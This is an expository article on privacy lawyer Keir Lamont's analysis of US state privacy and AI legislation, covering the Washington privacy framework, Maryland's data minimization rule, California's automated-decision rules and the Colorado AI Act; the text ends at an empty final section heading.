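# Keir Lamont on US State Privacy and AI Legislation

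## Keir Lamont's role and the laws under study

Keir Lamont is a privacy lawyer who for several years explained American state legislation on personal data and artificial intelligence for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, but state legislatures have written their own since 2018, borrowing heavily from one another. More recently, they have approached AI similarly. Lamont compared these texts to work out which earlier law a new bill copies, how a changed definition affects a company's duties, and how much a new right actually covers.

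Lamont studied political science and economics at the University of Florida and earned a law degree at Georgetown, according to his staff page at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). Before FPF, he worked at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association of technology companies, and at Ohio State University's Program on Data and Governance. An early speaker biography at the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists him as senior counsel at FPF. The society hosted him in webinars on state privacy bills and on lawsuits by individuals. His speaker page at the IAPP, the main professional association for privacy specialists, gives his later titles as director and then senior director, and lists talks from 2022 to 2025. He has since left FPF. Its staff page describes his role in the past tense but gives no leaving date or new position, and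 Tatiana Rice now leads the team.

### What FPF does and who pays for it

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as a "membership-focused" charity that serves senior privacy and AI executives and speaks publicly for "technology-optimistic" policy. Its legislation team tracks bills, compares new laws with old ones and works out what compliance would involve. FPF says on the team's page that it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills".

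The same page links to two exceptions to FPF's usual practice, both from 2019. In June, FPF wrote to New York's legislature to support a moratorium on facial recognition for security in public schools. In July, its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, called for giving the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, stronger powers to fine companies.

Most of FPF's funding comes from business. Polonetsky told a Senate committee in *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) that leading foundations and more than 150 companies supported FPF. In *FPF Clarifies Non-Partisan State Work* (2025), he put the private sector's share of funding at over 90 percent. The annual report also lists federal grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy for research on privacy-enhancing technologies, and support from the Gates Foundation and the Chan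 Zuckerberg Initiative for work on young people's privacy. Companies also contribute to FPF's work. Executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI sit on the founding leadership council of FPF's Center for AI, alongside academics, regulators and a Connecticut state senator. FPF wrote its best practices for AI in hiring with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, all of which sell hiring or employment software.

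Critics have attacked this arrangement. When FPF launched, the ACLU repeated a prediction by the news site Talking Points Memo that a corporate-funded privacy group would work to keep any reform mild. The Intercept (2019) criticized industry funding of Washington's privacy think tanks more broadly. It quoted Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, who said of such donations, "This is basically lobbying dollars". The article does not name FPF. It mainly criticizes the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had circulated a draft federal bill that would have nullified major state privacy laws. That group responded that it kept "clear lines between funding and policy positions".

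The other attack came from the right and concerned the government grants. On 7 April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), wrote to Polonetsky that FPF's role as a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view". Cruz listed FPF's comments to six federal bodies on AI questions. He also pointed out that FPF had removed a mention of President Biden's executive order on AI from the title of a February 2024 press release about its grants. In a press release about the letter, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the committee accused FPF of using federal grant money to promote state AI laws. In the letter itself, Cruz only asked to what extent the grants influenced FPF's state work, and he cited no payment that links the two. Polonetsky had already denied a link in February, when FPF withdrew from coordinating a working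 group of state lawmakers on AI. He wrote that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for that group or any other work on state legislation.

That denial comes from FPF itself, but nothing in Cruz's letter contradicts it. The retitled press release is better evidence, but it shows only that FPF adjusts its public language to suit the administration in office. FPF's corporate funding is a more serious concern, because an organization that serves privacy executives has good reason to emphasize the cost and difficulty of compliance. Still, FPF has published things its members might dislike. In the FPF report *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Francis (2024) named coordinated lobbying as one possible reason why other states chose a different model from California's privacy law, and cited *Politico*'s investigations of technology lobbyists. In any case, readers can check Lamont's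 interpretations against the statutes, which are public.

### Who signed what

That report is the work most often misattributed to Lamont. Jordan Francis, a lawyer on the legislation team, is the sole author of both the November 2024 edition and its update, *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). In the 2024 edition, Francis thanks Lamont and another colleague, Bailey Sanchez, for their contributions.

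Lamont gives his own views in signed posts and interviews. In December 2024, FPF published his essay "Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)" on its site, about what the coming year might bring in state privacy law. The title is a running joke of his. That month he wrote on Bluesky, under the display name Björn O'Connor-López, that he was about to get through a fourth straight year without making a legislative prediction. He also wrote a year-end review of state privacy law for the IAPP's *Privacy Advisor*. His fullest spoken statement is in a January 2025 panel interview, *What to Watch on US State Tech Policy in 2025* (Hendrix, 2025), which the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press published.

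The interview introduces him as the author of *The Patchwork Dispatch*, a LinkedIn newsletter. Each edition covers the "top 5" recent developments in consumer privacy legislation, regulation and enforcement across the country. The newsletter is billed as fortnightly, and the eight editions he announced between 27 December 2024 and 4 April 2025 came out exactly two weeks apart. Editions were titled "State Privacy & AI News" until February 2025 and "State Privacy News" from March. He still covered AI after the change, and the April edition previewed a California agency meeting that he thought could be among the year's most significant events for American AI governance. Between editions he posted shorter notes of the same kind. In January 2025 he reported the year's fourth and fifth comprehensive privacy bills within a day of each other. He expected little new in the Pennsylvania bill, whose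 sponsor had previously introduced a bill that followed the common pattern. He wrote that the Massachusetts bill drew on two failed federal bills and would create an entirely new framework.

Lamont shares credit for the papers he wrote with Tatiana Rice and Jordan Francis, and for a February 2025 chart he made with Francis and Sanchez that compares New York's health privacy bill with the rules in Washington State and Connecticut. Other people wrote much of FPF's work on AI bills. Rice alone signed the post that announced Colorado's AI law in May 2024, and FPF submitted testimony on Connecticut's AI bill under her name in February 2024.

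FPF's comments to regulators state the organization's position, even when they are listed under Lamont's name. The staff page shows three items under "Posts by Keir", but only "Five Big Questions" is a personal essay. The other two are FPF's comments to California's privacy agency on its proposed rules and an FPF statement on a vote in Congress. Both give FPF's position, though Lamont may well have drafted them.

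### How the state privacy laws work

Federal law protects some kinds of data, such as medical records and information about young children, but not most others. A general privacy law has been proposed but not passed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, testified against the latest version, the SECURE Data Act. It argued that a federal law with weak rules and broad preemption, which would override state laws, would be worse than no federal law.

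California acted first. Its legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative with much the same content, and voters strengthened the law through another initiative in 2020. By June 2024, nineteen states had what lawyers call a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data held by businesses across most industries. These laws do not cover government bodies, and outside California they usually exclude data about employees. They let residents see, correct, delete and export their data, and refuse certain uses of it. Francis estimated in 2025 that about 39 million people lived under California's law and 108 million under the other eighteen. Those eighteen all follow the framework of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never enacted.

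Counting these laws takes some care. Francis leaves out Florida because most of its law applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and meet one of three other tests, such as running a large app store. The annual report from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) includes Vermont among the states that expanded privacy law in 2024, but the governor vetoed Vermont's bill that year. No state enacted such a law in 2025. Vermont has since enacted one, and FPF now counts it as the twenty-third state.

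These statutes divide duties between two roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Most obligations fall on controllers, and only on those above a certain size. The threshold is commonly the data of 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if the company earns a set share of its revenue, often about a fifth, from selling data. Processors must follow the controller's instructions, help it answer residents' requests and sign a contract with prescribed terms. They have fewer duties because they seldom deal with the people whose data they hold, and so are badly placed to notify those people or to judge whether the processing is lawful.

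Drafters of state AI bills modeled the roles of developer and deployer on privacy law's processor and controller. The developer builds an AI system or substantially modifies it, and the deployer uses it on people. If a large landlord licenses software to score rental applications, the landlord is the controller under privacy law and the deployer under an AI statute. The vendor that runs the applicants' data through the software is a processor under privacy law and the developer under an AI statute. The parallel is useful but loose, because a processor acts on instructions, whereas a developer has settled most of what matters, including the training data and the design, before the landlord licenses the software. A law that put nearly all the duties on the deployer would miss those choices. When Lamont described the Colorado AI Act, the 2024 law that Colorado has since repealed and replaced,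 he stressed that it covered a system's full life cycle, from training data through distribution to use. AI statutes can also reach people whom privacy laws miss. Outside California, privacy laws mostly don't cover software that ranks job applicants, because they exclude employment data, but the Colorado AI Act covered hiring decisions.

Enforcement rests mostly with state attorneys general. In California, the attorney general shares the work with a dedicated agency that also writes detailed rules, and individuals may sue, but only over data breaches. Elsewhere, residents whose rights a company ignores must rely on the state to act on their complaints, so a law's force depends on one office's budget and willingness to enforce it. The original bill in Washington State failed because of a dispute over whether individuals should be able to sue. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said in the Tech Policy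 Press interview that small states such as Vermont and Maine often copy laws from states other than California because they cannot match its enforcement resources. Lamont called Texas a leader in enforcement, citing its activity on data from cars, chatbots and children's data, and named it his state to watch in 2025.

### What a count of "AI bills" counts

In the same interview, Lamont warned that people writing about state AI policy often "throw around numbers", such as 700 AI bills considered in a year and a hundred or so passed. These totals lump together technologies that have been in use for many years, such as automated decision systems, and recent ones such as foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They also mix very different kinds of legal intervention. Lamont advised asking which specific risk each bill addresses and what it requires someone to do.

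The figures from 2024 support Lamont's point. By most counts, he said, California passed 17 AI bills that year. Many concerned deepfakes in elections, and courts had already put some of those on hold. Two others required disclosures about synthetic content, one about the data used to train a system and one about marking its output. The governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that drew the most attention, which addressed catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The Colorado AI Act counts as only one law in the national total, but it placed duties on developers and deployers across housing, health care and other fields. A tally gives it the same weight as a rule on campaign videos, so the total is a poor measure of how heavily states regulate AI.

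The totals can also understate AI regulation, because they leave out laws that regulate AI but aren't classed as AI laws. Lamont expected much of the regulation of how companies build AI systems to come from existing comprehensive privacy laws.

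## State privacy laws and their rules on automated decisions

Most of those laws follow the model of the Washington Privacy Act, a Washington State bill, rather than the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Lamont told Hendrix in January 2025 that this had to do with how California legislates. Two ballot initiatives shaped the CCPA, so a very small group was "holding the pen", and parts of the text departed from what he called the "common international language of data privacy". The Washington bill started out quite narrow, he said, but improved as legislators reworked it over several sessions with an active civil society community taking part.

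The international language comes largely from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Francis explains that the Washington framework borrows many of the GDPR's terms and rights but omits its rule that a company needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Virginia enacted the first law based on the framework in 2021. Colorado and Connecticut then strengthened the framework, partly with ideas from California, such as a broad definition of "sale". States using the framework typically require consent before a company processes sensitive data, whereas California only lets people limit how a company uses it.

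Francis adds that California's law was an unstable template because initiatives, amendments and regulations changed it so often. Lobbying is also part of the explanation. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said in the same interview that industry promotes Connecticut's version in many states, a point missing from Lamont's account.

At the end of 2023, this convergence looked solid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* post for 2024 argued that the worst fears of a "patchwork" of conflicting laws had largely not come true, and that companies could build "one-size-fits-most" compliance programs. The post is unsigned. Lamont probably wrote it, since the title is his running joke and the last line recommends his newsletter, but Hendrix's interview confirms only that he wrote the essay for 2025. Two years later, Francis described the framework as increasingly fragmented.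 States now even use different tests for which companies their laws cover. Connecticut lowered its threshold to data on 35,000 residents and Montana to 25,000, while Texas and Nebraska exempt small businesses instead of counting residents.

### Maryland and the meaning of "necessary"

A typical Washington-style law limits the data a company collects to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it discloses. Francis calls this procedural data minimization, because the rule doesn't restrict what those purposes can be. A company that makes a weather app can largely satisfy the rule by disclosing that it collects users' contact lists for marketing.

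Maryland's 2024 law replaced this with a substantive rule. A company may collect personal data only if the data is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to supplying a particular product or service the person asked for. It may collect, use or share sensitive data only if doing so is "strictly necessary", and may not sell it at all.

In his *Five Big Questions* essay for 2025, Lamont called the change "potentially paradigm-shifting", then listed questions that such "necessity" rules leave open:

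- If a rule covers only collection, can a company later use the data for something unnecessary?
- What data is "reasonably" but not "strictly" necessary for the same service?
- Are advertising and data sales necessary for a company that lives on them?
- Does consent turn any use of data into a "requested" service?
- Can a company define its service to suit itself, for example as photo hosting that earns its revenue from selling data?

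The wording of Maryland's law settles some of these questions. For sensitive data, the rule covers use as well as collection, and the ban on sales rules out the photo-hosting argument. For ordinary data, the new limit applies only to collection. Later uses remain under the old rule, which allows any use that is compatible with the disclosed purposes or that the person consents to. Nobody had enforced the law by December 2025, when Francis listed much the same uncertainties.

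Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University doubted that this amounted to a new model. He pointed out to Lamont that Maryland's law still builds on the Washington framework and gives individuals no right to sue. Lamont agreed about the structure, down to the order of the sections, but thought some requirements potentially went "far further" than other states'. Brennen's point about lawsuits also bears on Lamont's list, because without private suits, courts will interpret "necessary" only in cases the attorney general brings.

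Fitzgerald defended the Maryland approach as a way to move the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to companies. Advocates have long argued that notice and consent puts that burden on individuals, because it rewards companies for burying broad disclosures in dense privacy notices. Fitzgerald said EPIC had drafted a model bill from a failed federal proposal, but state legislators did not want to stray far from the Washington framework, which many states had enacted. Maryland therefore inserted the federal bill's key protections into that framework. EPIC and Consumer Reports later did the same with Connecticut's law and offered the result to other states.

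By the end of 2025, no other state had enacted Maryland's data minimization rule in a comprehensive law. Connecticut rewrote its minimization clause that year but still tied collection to disclosed purposes, and Francis expected the change to have little effect. Massachusetts came closest to following Maryland when its Senate passed a similar bill 40–0.

### How the profiling opt-out works

The Washington framework typically lets residents refuse three uses of their data: targeted advertising, sale, and profiling for important decisions. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behavior. Take again the landlord whose software scores rental applications. From the elements Francis describes, a renter's right to refuse the scoring depends on the following steps:

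1. The landlord must be a controller above the state's size threshold, and no exemption may apply to the landlord or the data.
2. The software must profile the renter.
3. The profiling must further a decision with "legal or similarly significant effects". States usually define these as the provision or denial of lending, housing, insurance, education, employment, health care, criminal justice or essential goods and services.
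4. The decision must be as automated as the state's wording demands.
5. The renter must submit a request through a channel that the landlord provides.

State laws differ most in their wording on automation. Connecticut's original law covered only "solely automated" decisions, which gave companies a reason to have a person approve each score. Since 1 July 2026 it has covered "any automated decision". Colorado's regulations distinguish three levels of human involvement. They let a company decline an opt-out only if it makes certain disclosures and a person with the authority to change or influence the result meaningfully considers the data.

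Exemptions also limit which decisions the right covers. Lending is on the usual list of covered decisions, but fourteen of the nineteen laws that Francis surveyed exempt financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. States outside California that dropped this exemption kept others for banks and insurers. The laws also exclude government bodies, which removes most criminal justice decisions. Outside California they exclude employee data, so Francis considers it unclear how far the right extends to employment decisions. Housing is one of the few items on the list that remain largely covered.

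An opt-out also does little for someone who learns about the scoring only after a rejection. Minnesota addressed this in its 2024 law, the first to let people contest the result of profiling. A rejected renter can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. Where feasible, the company must also explain what the renter could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. If the data was inaccurate, the renter can have it corrected and the decision reevaluated. Connecticut adopted a narrower version in 2025. It does not require companies to explain how to get a different decision, and it allows reevaluation only for housing decisions.

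Lamont cited Minnesota's new right as an example of how legislators can add AI rules to a privacy law. In the same essay he suggested that privacy rules "may emerge as one of the more successful levers for governing AI". They already apply whenever an AI system collects, processes or outputs personal information, and they impose duties of transparency, security and risk assessment. Later amendments support his view. In 2025 Connecticut required impact assessments for profiling used in significant decisions, and Texas clarified that processors must help controllers meet their duties for personal data in AI systems.

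The claim is weaker for general-purpose models. State privacy laws typically exclude publicly available information, including material from widely distributed media, so a developer that trains a model on public web pages may avoid many of their requirements.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's statute directs the state's privacy agency to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), but it did not define the technology or specify which decisions the rules should cover. Before the agency had drafted any rules, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2023) sent it recommendations signed only by Lamont, FPF's director for US legislation. FPF warned that the term ADMT, read strictly, could cover spam filters, spellcheckers and GPS navigation, so it asked the agency to limit the rules to decisions with legal or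 similarly significant effects.

In the letter, FPF also asked for more protection in two respects. It wanted people to keep their opt-out rights when human review was a "rubber stamp", and cited a Portuguese university that used software to score how likely students were to have cheated in exams. Professors made the final decisions, but they had no criteria for evaluating the scores, and Portugal's data protection authority treated the decisions as fully automated. FPF also wanted the rules to cover "pipeline" decisions, such as scoring résumés before anyone decides whom to hire.

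The agency's draft of late 2023 was much broader. It proposed opt-outs in six situations, including significant decisions, the profiling of employees or students, and the profiling of people in public places. It covered systems that merely "facilitate" human decisions, while a California bill then under discussion required a system to be the "controlling factor". The Future of Privacy Forum objected in a 2024 post that several of the agency's triggers were "unmoored from any objective standard of individual harm". That criticism fits the public-places trigger well, since that trigger would have applied even if the profiling led to no decision about the person. It fits employee monitoring less well, because an employer's profile can affect pay and dismissal.

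The formal proposal of November 2024 changed the test to "substantially facilitate". The trade association NetChoice (2025) called the definition "catastrophically unsophisticated". Lamont, more mildly, told Hendrix that the proposed opt-outs seemed to go "a fair bit further" than other states' privacy laws and, in some ways, their AI laws. *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) summarizes the ten requests FPF filed on 19 February 2025 and lists no signatory.

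The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they became final that September. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) describes the final text, which can be compared with FPF's main requests.

| FPF's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Limit the rules to significant decisions (2023) | Met: the rules cover decisions on financial services, housing, education, employment and health care |
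| Do not accept rubber-stamp review (2023) | Met: a reviewer must understand the output, analyze it and have authority to change the decision |
| Cover "pipeline" decisions (2023) | Mostly unmet |
| Clarify "substantially facilitate" (2025) | The agency changed the test to "substantially replace" |
| Clarify "access to" a service (2025) | The agency deleted the phrase |
| Reconsider rules for training systems merely "capable" of certain uses (2025) | Met: training triggers only a risk assessment, which depends on the intended use |
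| Weigh benefits against risks after safeguards (2025) | Met |
| Reconsider making board members certify cybersecurity audits (2025) | Met: a senior executive attests instead |

FPF got most of what it asked for, but the table does not show that it persuaded the agency, because banks and business groups had also pressed for several of the same changes.

Job applicants gained the least from the rules, which cover software that rejects résumés on its own but not software that ranks them for a recruiter who reviews them properly. Even when the rules apply, an employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job and the software does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicant still has a right to notice and an explanation. Separate California regulations on employment discrimination apply even when software only supports a human's decision.

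A company whose human reviewers meet the rules' standard for involvement does not have to provide ADMT notices or opt-outs. Francis and Gluck consider that standard relatively high, and a token reviewer will not meet it. A company that falls under the rules can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision. The rules set no qualifications for these reviewers, so much will depend on how strictly the agency examines them.

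Where the opt-out applies, the business must explain its use of the technology before using it and offer at least two ways to opt out. A cookie banner is not enough. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements. Any use that starts later must comply from the start.

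### Did the agency exceed its powers?

Business groups argued that the agency was using a privacy law to regulate AI generally. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, said in February that the draft exceeded the agency's statutory authority, and the think tank TechFreedom (2025) was still objecting in June that the CCPA is a privacy statute. In a January letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published, nearly forty business groups cited the official impact assessment's cost estimate of $3.5 billion. They acknowledged but doubted its prediction that later savings would offset the costs.

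The letter also cited Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board and the author of the 2020 ballot initiative, who had said in November 2024 that the proposal went beyond the law's intent. According to FPF's 2024 post, Mactaggart had earlier called the agency "probably the only realistic" AI regulator in the country, which suggests that his objection did not come from hostility to the agency's role.

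In February 2025, the advocacy group EPIC praised the draft and suggested six ways to strengthen it. By June, after the agency had narrowed the text, EPIC argued that the new definition of ADMT was too narrow and left out harmful uses.

Industry's argument was strongest against the parts that the agency dropped. The statute explicitly mentions opt-outs from ADMT, so the agency clearly had the power to create some form of opt-out right. It had much less basis for regulating "artificial intelligence" as a separate category, and it removed that term after criticism, though it denied having exceeded its powers. EPIC was right that the protection shrank. The final rules give no ADMT opt-out for advertising, training or profiling in public places, and they may require only a risk assessment for systematic monitoring of employees and students.

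The changes also make Lamont's comparison with other states outdated. California's final list of decisions omits insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, which the typical Washington-style law includes. California still goes further by covering employees and requiring notice before a business uses the technology.

### The "Five Big Questions" and what happened next

Both posts identified developments to watch without making firm predictions. The post for 2024 named Kentucky and New York as states that might break with the Washington framework. Kentucky enacted a law on the standard framework, and New York enacted no comprehensive law. Maryland, which the post had not named as a candidate, departed furthest from the framework. The post also suggested asking which state would substantially revise its existing law, instead of which state would pass one next. That question proved more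 useful for 2025, when no state enacted a new comprehensive law but nine amended theirs.

In his essay for 2025, Lamont expected as much legislative activity as ever, but warned that fewer bills might become law if privacy became entangled with polarized issues such as immigration and health care. The number of new laws fell from seven in 2024 to none in 2025, but there is little evidence for his explanation. Massachusetts's bill passed the state Senate with no votes against it but did not become law that year. Francis suggests that the states most likely to act may have already done so, but cautions that the numbers may be too small to explain.

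After a pause in 2025, Oklahoma, Alabama and Louisiana enacted comprehensive privacy laws in 2026, bringing the total to 22, and Vermont then added its own. Alabama, Oklahoma and Vermont had all come close in 2025, so the pause was at least partly a delay in passing these laws.

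## What the Colorado AI Act required and why it was replaced

California regulated automated decisions through its privacy law, while Colorado passed a separate statute on AI, drawn largely from a Connecticut bill. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but, according to the Workforce Bulletin, urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before its effective date of 1 February 2026. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) reviewed the statute section by section in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* that July and noted where they expected problems.

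### Who had to do what

The Colorado AI Act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Rice and colleagues stressed that, unlike a privacy law, the Act set no minimum revenue or volume of data. It covered anyone who did business in Colorado and developed or used a high-risk system.

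Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as age, race or disability. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A company that met the Act's other requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to disprove.

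Rice and colleagues say that the duty of reasonable care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", for both developers and deployers. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), that limit applies only to developers. An employer that screened applicants with software sold for some other purpose would still have owed them reasonable care, but the vendor probably would not have.

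The Act deferred to other regulators by exempting insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms, banks examined under equally strict rules, and systems approved by a federal agency. Health care organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, were exempt when AI made recommendations that a provider had to take action to implement and that were not "high risk". Rice and colleagues found it unclear whether "high risk" had the Act's defined meaning there. The Act also excluded listed technologies such as calculators and spellcheckers, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Rice and colleagues wrote that critics might find that list redundant, but they thought the sponsor had probably included it to avoid the arguments about breadth that California's draft rules had provoked.

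### One rejected applicant

Suppose a Colorado employer with 60 full-time staff buys a résumé-ranking tool and rejects an applicant who lives in the state. Under the Act, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. According to the National Law Review, employers would "almost certainly" count as deployers, particularly in hiring.

The vendor had to give the employer a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, along with documentation of its training data, its limitations, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination and how the employer should monitor it. The vendor also had to publish a summary on its website of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks, and update the summary within 90 days of substantially modifying a system. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that the tool had caused discrimination, the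 vendor had 90 days to inform the attorney general and all known deployers. Industry objected that developers cannot easily find out what happens at their customers' sites.

The employer had more duties. The table lists them and shows which would still apply to a firm with 40 staff that does not train the tool on its own data.

| Employer's duty | Deadline | Firm with 40 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | At all times | Remains |
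| Run a risk management program | From the Act's start date, with regular reviews | Drops away |
| Complete an impact assessment | On deployment, then at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification becomes available | Drops away |
| Keep the assessments and related records | For three years after the tool's final use | Drops away |
| Check that the tool is not causing discrimination | By the start date, then at least once a year | Drops away |
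| Describe its high-risk systems on its website | From the start date, with periodic updates | Drops away |
| Notify the applicant that it uses the tool | Before the decision | Remains |
| Give reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal | After the rejection, with no fixed deadline | Remains |
| Report discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Within 90 days of the discovery | Remains |
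| Give the attorney general its risk policy, assessments and records | Within 90 days of a request | Little left to hand over |

The impact assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, the data it used, its performance metrics, and how the employer monitored it. The risk program had to be reasonable given the employer's size and a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

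Before the decision, the applicant would have received a plain-language description of the tool, its purpose and the employer's contact details. After the rejection, the employer would have had to state its principal reasons, including how far the ranking had contributed and what data the tool had used from which sources. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if "technically feasible", unless an appeal was against the applicant's interest, for instance because delay could endanger someone's life. Neither exception would help an employer much here, since a person can read a résumé. Rice and colleagues compared these rights to Minnesota's right to contest profiling, which does not explicitly provide for human review.

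The exemption for small deployers was narrower than the brief suggests. The brief mentions two conditions, fewer than 50 full-time employees and no training on the firm's own data. The statute also required that the firm use the tool only as the developer intended, that any continued learning draw on data from other sources, and that the firm pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment it received from the developer. These conditions had to hold for as long as the firm used the tool, so a growing company would have lost the exemption when it reached 50 full-time employees.

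### How much the software must matter

All these duties depended on the ranking being a "substantial factor" in the rejection. That September, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) published a longer report, *U.S. State AI Legislation*. They called the required role of the AI system the "most debated and difficult factor" for state lawmakers and compared three tests for it.

Suppose that 200 people apply, the tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 résumés before inviting five people to interview.

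- **"Facilitate"** is the lowest threshold, which California's privacy agency used in its first draft. The tool clearly facilitates the choice of whom to interview. The software that schedules the interviews arguably does too.
- **"Substantial factor"** is the middle threshold. In Colorado it meant AI output that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering its outcome. The ranking meets this test for all 200 applicants. It would probably do so even if the recruiter read every résumé with the scores in view, because the output needs only to be *capable* of changing the result.
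- **"Controlling factor"** is the highest threshold. It comes from a 2023 California bill that did not define it. An applicant ranked 150th could argue that the ranking controlled the outcome, since nobody read the résumé. An applicant ranked 15th, whose résumé the recruiter read and rejected, would probably have no protection.

Industry representatives told lawmakers that a low threshold could cover calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups argued that a high threshold could let companies escape regulation by having a person rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Neither side supported the middle option, which industry found unclear and civil society found too weak.

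Rice and colleagues cite some evidence for the civil rights side. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Researchers who checked 391 employers there found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. These low counts suggest that a disclosure law is hard to enforce when each company decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. They don't prove widespread evasion, because they don't show how many of the employers used software covered by the law.

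### Discrimination and how to test for it

Colorado imposed a duty of care instead of prohibiting algorithmic discrimination outright, which the District of Columbia had considered. If the tool ranked older applicants lower, a prohibition could make the employer liable for that result alone. Under the duty of care, the attorney general would ask whether the employer had taken reasonable precautions, given the circumstances and industry standards. In the July brief, Rice and colleagues concluded that the Act probably did not impose strict liability. The words "reasonable care" and the presumption support this reading. Industry liked the approach, but consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

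The Colorado act and California's AB 2930 differed less than the brief implies. The brief cites AB 2930 as an example of a prohibition, but by September the same authors were reporting that a newer version barred a tool only if an impact assessment identified a reasonable risk of discrimination.

The brief also interprets the Act as covering disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a tool that marks down gaps in employment might disadvantage mothers even if nobody intended it. Polis wanted the legislature to focus mainly on intentional discrimination. Federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates argued that any AI discrimination rule had to include disparate impact, and the case is strong for software, which has no intent to prove. The statute's words "treatment or impact" support the brief's reading. But the impact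 also had to be "unlawful", and existing law does not treat every disparate impact as illegal. A later bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have removed some doubt by defining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law.

The Act did not tell employers how to measure bias. Rice and colleagues saw this as a way to avoid the problems of New York City's law, whose critics say its audits require potentially unreliable statistics that can diverge from the "four-fifths" rule in civil rights law. That rule of thumb treats a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a hiring tool advanced 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio would be 70 percent. A Colorado employer could have chosen a different measure, such as whether the tool predicted job performance equally well for both groups, and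 recorded a good result. Civil society groups objected to this leeway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A First for AI*, a summary of the brief, asked whether some metrics might be unreasonable. The attorney general could have answered that question in rules on impact assessments. Because the Act never took effect, nobody knows whether its flexibility would have worked better than New York's audits.

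The brief left open how the Act would interact with civil rights law, including whether the attorney general could bring two claims for the same conduct, whether applicants could use the disclosures in their own lawsuits, and whether a company sued under civil rights law could point to its compliance with the Act. The statute settled more of the last question than the brief indicates. It confined the presumption and its special defenses to cases brought by the attorney general, so neither would have protected the employer in an applicant's discrimination suit. The employer could still have tried to use its testing as evidence, and nothing in the Act stopped the applicant from using the employer's stated reasons as evidence too.

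### The 30-day cure period

The Act also gave companies a defense if they discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. According to the September report, a company under Connecticut's or Colorado's framework had to cure the violation within 30 days and provide notice and evidence of the cure, but the July brief gives no time limit.

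The brief is right about Colorado, where the General Assembly set no 30-day limit, although a company had to show the attorney general that it met the conditions. The report describes the two states' frameworks together, so the figure may come from Connecticut's bill. Both papers also treat compliance with NIST's framework as enough, which makes the defense sound slightly easier than it was. The statute required both NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, unless the company followed another framework that was at least as strict as the Act or that the attorney general had designated.

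### Delay and replacement

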